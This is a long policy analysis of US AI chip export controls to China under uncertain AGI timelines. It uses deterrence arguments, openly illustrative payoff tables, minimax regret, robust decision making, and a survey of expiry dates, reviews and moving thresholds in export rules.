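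The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because percentages are a poor measure of a lead and even a few months can matter in a fast takeoff. The second relies heavily on research about environmental rules, which may not apply to AI. The third is the strongest, because a country can be harmed by its own unsafe AI whether or not China is behind.

There is some evidence that race arguments affect domestic policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but the moratorium didn't become law. Politicians have used the race as a reason to remove safeguards, but this example doesn't show that AI became less safe as a result.

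### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that states might attack each other's AI projects, and think this could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

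If one country tries to build superintelligence before everyone else, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it. It may dominate them if it succeeds, and they may all die if it loses control of the AI. Its data centers are also large, fragile and hard to hide. The rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks on the data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb them. A country that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they propose that governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and make their projects more transparent to each other.

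If "Superintelligence Strategy" is right, China would sabotage the leading project before the United States could use its advantage, so the argument from a critical window fails at its last step. The paper still supports strict tracking of AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, and more chip factories in the United States in case of a war over Taiwan.

Critics have focused on how well a rival can observe AI progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, whereas nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival, and that sabotage might only delay the project. Their first point gained support in 2026, when METR could estimate Anthropic's pace of progress only within a wide range, even with the company's internal data. A foreign intelligence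 agency would probably know less, so it could miss a real takeoff or attack because of an imaginary one.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that states have often deterred each other without precise red lines. That is true, but states have a mixed record of attacking in time. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided not to.

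A simple calculation shows how much the threat depends on beliefs about AGI. Let p be the chance that the rival's project leads to domination, q the chance that an attack prevents this, L the loss from being dominated, and C the expected cost of the attack, including the risk of war. Attacking makes sense only if

p × q × L > C.

If L is 100, C is 20 and q is one half, an attack is worthwhile only if p is above 40 percent. A government that puts p at 5 percent will not attack, so its rival has little reason to fear sabotage. The threat of sabotage can therefore deter a race only if the government that is behind thinks p is high.

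### Whether China is racing to AGI

Most public evidence suggests that the Chinese government cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI development with a strong focus on applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for new kinds of AI devices and agents of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030, but it sets no date for AGI.

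China's import policy also suggests that its leaders expect a long contest. Beijing discouraged companies from buying H20 and H200 chips, whereas a government that expected AGI in 2028, and thought the first country to build it would rule the rest, should have bought every one it could get. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. But Beijing may also have been bargaining, or smuggled and rented chips may already have met its most urgent needs.

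Some evidence goes against this. The Politburo endorsed work on AGI in 2023, and China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has long described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the same of Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic were likewise pursuing AGI well before Washington took much interest. The Chinese state could also have a secret program, and its absence from public documents would be only weak evidence that none exists.

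China could also start racing in response to American policy. If American officials keep saying that the winner takes everything, and keep tightening export controls for that reason, Chinese officials may come to believe them. This is why the Cairo Review calls the arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". So far, though, China's adoption targets and reluctance to buy chips suggest that it is not racing.

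### Whether a lead makes restraint easier

Supporters of controls have a good reply to the argument about safety, which is that controls make AI safer by making the race less close. A company that is 18 months ahead can stop for six months to test a dangerous model and still be a year ahead, while a company with a two-month lead would lose it.

This is partly right in the model in Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, and a disaster at 0.

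With two teams that know each other's ability, the follower would cut its safety as far as (1 − e) × s to beat a leader with safety s. Below that, it would rather let the leader win. The leader can be safer than this by at most its advantage in ability, Δ, so s = (1 − e) × s + Δ, which gives

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

In the model, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.6. If the controls also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.38, slightly lower than before the controls. These numbers are invented, but the model includes the effects that both sides of the debate describe. Controls make the leader safer only if they increase its lead proportionally more than they increase enmity.

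The model has only two teams, but several American companies are racing each other. An American lead over China doesn't put any of these companies ahead of the others, so they could use that lead to slow down only if the government made them or they all agreed to.

A lead might also help the United States bargain. China wants better chips, so Washington could offer some in exchange for inspections of large training runs or limits on dangerous AI. The 2025 truce shows that Beijing will make concessions to have an American control suspended. But those concessions concerned rare earths rather than AI safety, and the truce gave both governments a reason to create new restrictions that they can later trade away.

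The diplomacy of 2026 shows that controls and safety talks can at least coexist. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen, days after the new chip rule, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This counts against the Cairo Review's claim in 2025 that American policy would keep blocking progress on international AI safety. However, neither side has explained how the military agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, so there is no sign that Washington made concessions on chips to get it.

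Trading chips for safety promises would be difficult because China could break the promises and keep the chips. Washington could reduce this risk by selling a few chips at a time and continuing only while inspectors were satisfied. It would also have to make the offer while China still needed the chips, probably before the mid-2030s based on the production estimates.

### Escalation on short and long timelines

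If AGI arrives around 2028, the dangers will arise at the same time. The United States will still need Chinese rare earths, China will still need TSMC's chips, and both governments will have to judge each other's projects with almost no experience. New controls would be most valuable to the United States just when China had the strongest reason to respond with something worse than licensing requirements on mineral exports. The two governments would also have little time to work out inspections, so even modest communication between them could help a lot.

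If AGI arrives after 2040, neither side has much reason to attack a data center in 2028. The danger instead builds up slowly, through repeated restrictions and retaliation. Suppose short timelines bring a 5 percent chance of a serious military crisis each year for three years, and long ones a 1 percent chance each year for twenty. The total risk is

1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14% and 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

So even a much smaller annual risk can add up to the same total risk over enough years, with no decisive advantage to justify it. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure how much the controls change the chance of war.

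After twenty years of controls, the two countries would also depend on each other less. The United States would probably have other sources of rare earths, and China would probably have its own advanced chips. Each would be harder to coerce but would also lose less by fighting. But long timelines also give governments time to develop inspections, test them on small agreements and fix them when they fail. Governments will waste much of that time if they treat every year as their last chance to act.

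## Choosing a policy without knowing the timeline

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, supported the chip controls without assuming that AGI was near. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had treated powerful AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility" when making policy, but didn't consider it certain even by 2030. The host, Nathan Labenz, was less sure about the controls if AGI didn't arrive by 2030, because China might build a chip industry in the meantime. Sullivan answered that advanced chips help a country gain a military and intelligence advantage, so the United States shouldn't give them to a competitor.

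That is a reason to want controls on any timeline, but it doesn't show that they do more good than harm on every timeline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, advises governments to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of optimizing for one forecast. Military planners already prepare this way for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Chip policy is harder because a policy that helps in one future may do harm in another.

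### Expected value

Suppose the US government can choose between strict denial (no advanced chips for China), limited sales (capped numbers of older chips) and open sales. AGI may arrive by 2030, between 2030 and 2040, or later. RAND (2025) calls the 2030 to 2040 window plausible. The payoffs below are invented and represent the total benefit to the United States in arbitrary units.

| Policy | AGI by 2030 | AGI between 2030 and 2040 | AGI later |
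|---|---|---|---|
| Strict denial | 60 | 30 | −20 |
| Limited sales | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Open sales | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Strictly denying chips to China works best if AGI comes early, because China has no time to replace them. If AGI comes late, the policy does harm, assuming it speeds up China's chip industry and makes American firms lose their customers.

The expected value of a policy is its average payoff, weighted by how likely each case is. Let p be the chance of AGI by 2030, and suppose the middle case has a 30 percent chance. The late case then has a chance of 0.7 − p, and the expected values are:

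- strict denial: 60p + 30 × 0.3 − 20 × (0.7 − p) = 80p − 5
- limited sales: 30p + 25 × 0.3 + 5 × (0.7 − p) = 25p + 11
- open sales: 0p + 5 × 0.3 + 20 × (0.7 − p) = 15.5 − 20p

Open sales are best if p is below 10 percent, limited sales are best between 10 and about 29 percent, and strict denial is best above that.

Real forecasts fall on both sides of these thresholds. Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50 percent before 2029, Erdil about 20 percent, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about 20 percent by 2039. The forecasts are for somewhat different events, and the split of the remaining probability in the table below is a guess.

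| Forecast | By 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | Later | Strict denial | Limited sales | Open sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to Kokotajlo's | 50% | 30% | 20% | **35** | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Similar to Erdil's | 20% | 30% | 50% | 11 | **16** | 11.5 |
| Similar to the median expert's | 5% | 15% | 80% | −8.5 | 9.25 | **16.75** |

With the same payoffs, the three forecasts lead to three different policies. The choice also depends on using the whole forecast rather than only its median. Erdil's median date is 2040, and a government that planned only for AGI in 2040 would choose strict denial, the best policy for the middle case. But Erdil's forecast includes a large chance of a later date, when denial does harm, so limited sales have a higher expected value. The LessWrong essay *Broad Timelines* recommends planning with the full spread of dates for similar reasons.

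### Minimax regret

Expected value doesn't help much when officials can't agree on the probabilities, but they can compare regrets instead. Regret is how much less a policy yields than the best policy would have yielded in the future that occurs. If AGI arrives by 2030, for example, limited sales yield 30 and strict denial would have yielded 60, so the regret from choosing limited sales is 30.

| Policy | Regret if AGI by 2030 | Regret if between 2030 and 2040 | Regret if later | Largest regret |
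|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict denial | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Limited sales | 30 | 5 | 15 | **30** |
| Open sales | 60 | 25 | 0 | 60 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here means limited sales. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in 1951 for people who can't assign any probabilities (Bonanno, 2021, *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*).

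The rule is very pessimistic because it considers only the worst case for each policy. Bonanno describes a milder version, which gives weight α to a policy's largest regret and 1 − α to its smallest. Strict denial then scores 40α, and limited sales score 30α + 5(1 − α) = 5 + 25α. A lower score is better, so strict denial is the better choice if α is below one third. Limited sales lose some of their appeal under this version because, although they are tolerable for every date, they are never the best policy, so their smallest regret is 5 rather than 0.

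Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding a policy nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose a hawkish official proposes a total blockade of all chips and chipmaking tools, with payoffs of 80, 10 and −60. Its largest regret is 80, so it isn't chosen. But adding it raises the best possible payoff for early AGI from 60 to 80, which raises the largest regret of limited sales to 50. Strict denial still has a largest regret of 40, so it becomes the choice. Anyone who can add extreme options to the list can therefore influence the result.

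### If China would build its own chips anyway

The most doubtful number in the payoff table may be the −20 for strict denial if AGI comes late. It is based on the assumption that the controls cause China to make its own chips much sooner. The International Center for Law & Economics warns of this, but FDD (2025) and Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* dispute that the controls have this effect.

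If China pursues self-supply just as hard whatever Washington does, strict denial causes much less harm in the late case. American firms still lose some sales, but denial also slows Chinese weapons programs in the meantime, so its payoff might be 5 instead of −20. Its largest regret then falls from 40 to 15, half that of limited sales. Strict denial would yield 60, 30 and 5, compared with 30, 25 and 5 for limited sales, so limited sales would not be the better choice under any forecast of AGI.

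Open sales could still be better than both, but only if early AGI is very unlikely. With a 30 percent chance of the middle case, strict denial now has the highest expected value if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 4 percent, a threshold down from 29 percent. So changing one assumption about Chinese industry can matter more than a large disagreement about timelines.

Open sales would still score higher on the median expert's forecast, by 16.75 to 11.5. But their 20 points in the late case are based on China remaining dependent on American chips. If China will replace those chips whatever happens, that number should fall too. If it falls to 10, the expected value of open sales on the expert forecast drops to 8.75, and strict denial is the best policy even for someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI comes after 2040.

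The −20 could instead understate how much the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. A government would then need to be even more confident that AGI will arrive early to justify strict denial.

### Testing a policy until it fails

Changing one number at a time can miss combinations that cause trouble. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a more systematic approach at RAND, called robust decision making. It is designed for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to results, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes. All three problems apply to chip controls.

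Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best policy for it. In robust decision making, they start with a policy and simulate it in hundreds or even millions of possible futures. They look for the futures in which it has high regret, meaning that it does much worse than the best available policy. They then work out what those futures have in common and change the policy to do better in them. The goal is a policy that does reasonably well across many futures and by the standards of people with different values, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

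*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency had made a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, and in 120 of them it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency expected. The high costs came from a combination of less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reservoirs, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. When the agency kept the same first steps but planned to check supply and demand every five years and correct any growing gap, the number of expensive futures fell to about 30. Some extra investment in recycling and storage reduced it to 25.

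The table below applies a very small version of this test to strict denial. It varies the chance of AGI by 2030 and the payoff of strict denial if AGI comes late, and shows which policy has the highest expected value for each combination. The 30 percent chance of the middle case and the other invented payoffs stay the same.

| Chance of AGI by 2030 | Late payoff of denial: −20 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
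| 5% | Open sales | Open sales | Open sales | Denial |
| 15% | Limited sales | Limited sales | Denial | Denial |
| 25% | Limited sales | Denial | Denial | Denial |
| 35% | Denial | Denial | Denial | Denial |

Strict denial is best in 10 of the 16 combinations. It does worst when early AGI is unlikely and the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking a lot. It is best in every column if early AGI has a 35 percent chance, and in every row if the late payoff is 5. So an official who was sure of either number could often choose a policy without knowing the other.

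It may be easier to learn about Chinese chipmaking than about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters whose AGI dates differ by twenty years may still disagree in 2030, whereas analysts can already count Huawei's chips and see which machines Chinese fabs buy. Analysts can't observe what China would have done without the controls, but they can compare the parts of its industry that the controls affected with the rest.

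RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how much a policy estimate can depend on an assumption about someone else's behavior. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks, and in 2007 Congress debated whether to continue the program. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the program's cost to taxpayers depended mostly on that assumption and on the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. If Congress compensated owners at almost any level, the program saved taxpayers money. The effect of chip controls similarly depends on how China responds, and many people who argue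 for or against the controls assume what that response will be.

### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan later addressed the problem of choosing under uncertainty in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with Tal Feldman. They ask three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time and remain uneven? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for others to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using what exists? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

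| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China is racing | What the article implies for export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten them as far as the government can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | No specific advice, but protect compute, model weights and talent |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Nearly useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy some time |
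| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | No specific advice; use a brief lead to strengthen defenses and spread American systems |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Still valuable, but they shouldn't hinder the use of American AI abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | No specific advice; give partners access but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American systems |
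| 8 | No | Easy | No | No specific advice; make American and allied systems the world's default |

Export controls lose most of their value in worlds where catching up is easy, whether or not superintelligence is possible. Controls still slow China down in World 5, where AI never becomes superintelligent, because China can't easily copy American advances. In World 3, superintelligence is possible, but chip controls are nearly useless if China has built good chips of its own.

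In February 2026, Brookings argued for looser controls on the premise that superintelligence was not imminent. By Sullivan and Feldman's reasoning, that premise would not be enough even if true, because the United States could be in World 5. Brookings' claim that a Chinese company had built a competitive model using only Chinese chips was a better argument, since that suggests catching up is easy.

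How easily China can catch up depends on whether it is trying to match American models or American chips. Chinese models are usually several months behind American ones, while Huawei's best chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and it makes far fewer of them. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that a model may be easy to copy even when the hardware behind it is not. That scenario is probably the closest to the situation in 2026. If copying comes from distillation, theft or better algorithms, they think chip controls are less compelling but can still buy time.

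None of the three questions is about when AGI will arrive, but the date affects the answers. If AI levels off in 2030 and reaches superintelligence in 2045, the United States spends fifteen years in one of the last four worlds before it enters one of the first four. By then China may have its own chipmaking machines, so it could catch up much more easily than in 2026. A government that expects World 1 may end up in World 3 if it has to wait long enough.

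The article advises officials to choose the world they consider most likely, test each policy in it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. They should know which policies work in several worlds, which they can reverse, and which would do damage if their main assumption is wrong. It also calls for intelligence agencies to look for signs that the world is changing, for example by tracking how quickly rivals reproduce a breakthrough.

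This framework is clearer than most arguments about chip policy, which depend on an unstated assumption about which world we are in. But it doesn't give officials a way to compare policies whose effects differ from world to world. Lempert and colleagues made this criticism of scenario planning in general in 2003, and added that any small set of scenarios is somewhat arbitrary. For example, Sullivan and Feldman treat the speed of takeoff mostly as an extreme version of "hard to catch up", although it greatly affects how much a lead is worth.

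Some policies would be useful in most of the eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman mention energy, scientific research, talent and work with allies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster however AGI develops. The strategy isn't meant to win a race or slow one down. A government could adopt it without knowing which chip policy is right, and it would help if the government had chosen the wrong one.

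### Which mistakes a government can undo

A policy is less risky if the government can change it after learning more. Neither selling chips nor refusing to sell them is fully reversible, but if either turned out to be a mistake, the harm would come at a different speed.

The United States can't recall a chip after Nvidia has delivered it. If Washington allows open sales in 2027 and AGI arrives in 2029, Chinese companies will have two years of American chips in their data centers, and a new ban will only stop further deliveries. This matters less if AGI is far away, because today's chips will be obsolete by 2040. Allowing sales of chipmaking machines would be a more lasting mistake, because a fab can use a lithography machine for decades. Even if ASML stopped servicing it, Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned from it.

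Lost customers are a slower problem, since a few more switch to Huawei each year. According to a CSIS study cited by Abiri, Chinese buyers respond to controls by designing American parts out of their products, which makes the controls less effective in the long run. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* makes a similar argument about "permanent alternatives" to American products.

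A government that wrongly denies chips usually has more time to correct the mistake than one that wrongly sells them. If AGI comes early, open sales do damage before anyone can respond. If it comes late, the government has years to relax a ban, although it won't recover everything the ban cost.

Washington could deny chips until 2030 and then relax the controls if AGI has not arrived. It still wouldn't know whether AGI was coming in 2033 or 2045, so relaxing the controls would lose some of the benefit in the middle case. Suppose the payoffs are 60 for early AGI, 20 for the middle case and 0 for the late case, compared with 60, 30 and −20 under permanent denial. The largest regret is 20, lower than for any of the original three policies. If the middle case has a 30 percent chance and AGI by 2030 has probability p, the expected value is 60p + 6. This is the highest of the four policies when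 p is between about 14 and 55 percent, and permanent denial is better only above that range.

This is a good argument for temporary denial, but it depends on the government relaxing the controls in 2030. Officials who have spent a decade expecting AGI within two years may still expect it within two years in 2030. The plan therefore needs something that makes a future government reconsider, such as an expiry date. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence would force a review. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would count against assuming a long timeline.

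Flexibility also creates uncertainty for chip companies, which plan factories years ahead. Chatham House notes that Washington's inconsistent positions have made even short-term decisions deeply uncertain for companies in the supply chain. A policy that changes on a known schedule, or after an event specified in advance, should cause less uncertainty than one that changes after a meeting between Nvidia's chief executive and the president.

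### Guessed payoffs and a rival that reacts

All these calculations depend on payoffs that nobody knows. The 60 for strict denial combines military power, company profits, the risk of war and the safety of AI, which have no common unit. Small changes to that number can reverse the result. If smuggling and rented chips cut the early benefit of strict denial to 30, the same as for limited sales, strict denial has the higher expected value only if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 64 percent.

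People with the same forecast may also value the same policy differently. Someone who worries more about unsafe AI than about a Chinese lead might give strict denial a negative payoff for early AGI if it makes both countries race harder. Another person might give it a high payoff for the same date, because a larger American lead leaves more time for safety tests. The calculation can't settle their disagreement, but they can use it to see that they disagree about racing rather than timelines.

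The calculations treat the probabilities as fixed, but chip policy may change them. Under Erdil's forecast, strict denial has an expected value of 11 and limited sales 16. If strict denial starts an all-out race that raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from 20 to 30 percent, its expected value rises to 80 × 0.3 − 5 = 19. Strict denial then appears to be the best policy because it makes AGI arrive sooner, even if the race makes everyone less safe.

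The error comes from comparing payoffs across dates. If every policy faces the same probabilities, it doesn't matter whether early AGI is good or bad overall, because raising or lowering every payoff in the early-AGI column by 100 points affects all the policies equally. But if a policy changes the probabilities, an analyst has to decide how good or bad early AGI is in itself, which is much harder than deciding which chip policy is better if AGI arrives early.

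China's decisions depend on American policy too. Sullivan and Feldman write that export controls can make it harder or easier for China to catch up, and that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. The United States can therefore partly influence the answers to two of their three questions.

Game theory is better suited to this problem than a table of fixed payoffs. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* models the controls as a game in which the United States moves first and China chooses its response. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another model, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones allow persistent evasion, so the best policy lies in between. But a model of this kind depends on an assumption about how strongly the rival responds to stricter controls,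 which is the same uncertain number that determined the result of the payoff table.

Game-theoretic models can also include choices that the table leaves out. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up as both sides advance, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. If so, Washington should also consider offering China chips in return for verified limits on dangerous AI, and estimate that policy's payoff for each date.

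## Expiry dates, reviews and triggers in export control rules

If Washington plans to deny China chips only until 2030, something has to make officials reconsider the policy in 2030. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends flexible controls, because static ones can become irrelevant or even counterproductive as chips and AI change. Lawmakers have four main ways to build in that flexibility:

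- **Sunset clause.** The rule ends on a set date unless the government renews it.
- **Scheduled review.** Officials must examine the rule by a set date, but it stays in force unless they change it.
- **Moving threshold.** The limit rises or falls automatically with the technology.
- **Trigger.** A measured event changes the rule or starts a review.

### How these devices have worked

American export control law used to have a sunset clause. The Export Administration Act of 1979 expired for the last time in August 2001, and Congress did not pass a full replacement until 2018. For those 17 years, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. The expiry therefore moved much of the decision from Congress to the White House.

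Reviews can also favor the status quo. Under the Trade Act of 1974, certain tariffs end after four years unless an industry that benefits from them asks to keep them. If one does, the US Trade Representative must review how well the tariffs have worked. After such a review of the 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods, the Biden administration kept them in May 2024 and raised several, doubling the rate on semiconductors to 50 percent.

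Japan's Top Runner program, which dates from the late 1990s, is an example of a moving threshold. Regulators find the most energy-efficient product of its kind on the market and use it to set the standard that all manufacturers must reach by a later year. The next standard for refrigerators therefore gets stricter when the best refrigerator becomes more efficient.

The 1979 export law also contained a trigger based on foreign availability. If the Commerce Department found that communist countries could get enough comparable goods elsewhere, it had to drop the license requirement unless the president objected on security grounds. In 1989 the department used this test to drop the requirement for ordinary office computers sold to the Soviet bloc, over the Pentagon's objections. The chip controls would easily survive the same test in 2026 because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's,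 but they might not survive it in the late 2030s.

### What American rules and bills contain

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the chip controls, has no expiry date. It requires yearly reports to Congress and a continuing search for new technologies to control, but neither requirement makes an existing chip rule lapse.

The Act also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue rules quickly. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Act to issue the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers without asking for comments first. BIS called this an "interim final" rule, but the label doesn't mean the rule is temporary. BIS gave the same label to its 2022 and 2023 chip rules and to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).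 The 2022 controls are still in force, with amendments, after four years.

Morrison Foerster lists several deadlines for the November rule, but none of them ends it. BIS filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a license, and some shipments already on their way get 30 days' grace. The commerce secretary can tighten the rule by adding countries to the five that now need licenses.

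A regular review might have closed the data center loophole sooner. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS decided in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. So for four years after the October 2022 controls, Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. A mandatory review every five years would have required BIS to reconsider the decision in 2019 and 2024.

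A sunset clause should state which older rules come back when the newer one ends, as the AI Diffusion Rule shows. Its country quotas covered only 2025 through 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, but BIS stopped enforcing the whole rule before they mattered. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the rule had moved an older license requirement, for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, into a different section of the regulations. Exporters then asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed that it did, in guidance dated May 31, 2026, a year after it gave up the Diffusion Rule.

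Some expiry dates bring restrictions back. The government suspended the Affiliates Rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and the rule returns automatically unless officials extend the suspension. This is useful in negotiations because the other side has to keep its promises to get an extension.

Congress may soon add time limits of its own. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding several chip bills to the annual defense bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already refuses to license those chips, so the ban would mainly stop the administration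 from reversing that policy.

If the ban becomes law in December 2026, the 18 months will end in June 2028. That is an odd date for anyone who expects AGI around then, because the government could allow sales again just when they would be most dangerous. The ban is for "at least" 18 months, though, so BIS could keep refusing licenses afterwards.

| Law, rule or bill | Expiry date or required review |
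|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | No expiry date; yearly reports to Congress |
| Chip and equipment rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 | No expiry date |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Quotas for 2025 through 2027 only; BIS has rescinded the rule |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | November 9, 2026 |
| Rule on overseas data centers, November 2026 | Deadlines for comments and licenses, but none that ends the rule |
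| AI Overwatch Act (bill) | Ban on Blackwell-class sales lasts at least 18 months |

The pending Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to cover rented chips. The 2018 Act is permanent, so the new power would last until Congress repealed it unless the bill included its own end date. A review of the power after two or three years would make sense, because restrictions on renting chips affect AI companies quickly.

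The MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking machines would take much longer to affect AI. Grunewald estimates that equipment controls starting in 2027 would not affect Chinese AI models until about 2032. A review in 2029 could examine whether Chinese fabs were buying more Chinese machines, but it would be too early to judge the effect on AI.

### A fixed limit and a moving one

BIS has revised its chip rules about once a year since 2022, although nothing required it to. A moving threshold would make some of these revisions unnecessary.

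The current limit for China is fixed. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip can get case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory is slow enough. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS probably set the limit to fit products that already existed.

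A moving rule could instead allow any chip no better than the best one of four years earlier, which is roughly two generations. If S is a chip's score and F(t) is the score of the best chip on sale in year t, the two rules are:

- fixed: S < 21,000
- moving: S ≤ F(t − 4)

Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The moving limit is the score of the best chip from four years earlier. In 2026 that chip is the H100 of 2022, which scores about 15,800. If scores double every two years after the B200, the best chips will score 72,000 in 2026 and 288,000 in 2030, so the limit in 2030 will be 72,000.

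| | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Moving limit | 15,800 | 72,000 |
| H200 (15,800) | Eligible under both | Eligible under both |
| B200 (36,000) | Barred under both | Barred under the fixed limit, eligible under the moving one |
| Fixed limit as a share of the best chip | 29% | 7% |
| Moving limit as a share of the best chip | 22% | 25% |

A fixed limit and a moving limit treat both Nvidia chips the same way in 2026 but differ a lot by 2030. The fixed limit gets stricter every year without a new decision, while the moving limit lets China's computing power grow but keeps it about equally far behind.

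Someone who expects AGI around 2030 should prefer the fixed limit, but the moving limit looks better if timelines are long. Huawei plans a chip close to the B200 for late 2028, so by 2030 a fixed limit could stop Nvidia from selling China a chip that Huawei already sells there. The ban would still limit China's supply, because Nvidia could provide far more chips than Huawei, but it would also protect Huawei from competition.

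Companies could also manipulate a moving limit. For example, Nvidia might sell a few extremely powerful and expensive chips to raise F(t) so that its older products qualify sooner. BIS could prevent this by counting only chips that have sold in large numbers.

### Signals that could change the policy

A useful trigger needs a measurement that both supporters and opponents of the controls would accept, and it should be clear beforehand what the government will do in response.

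| Signal | Who could measure it | What it would favor |
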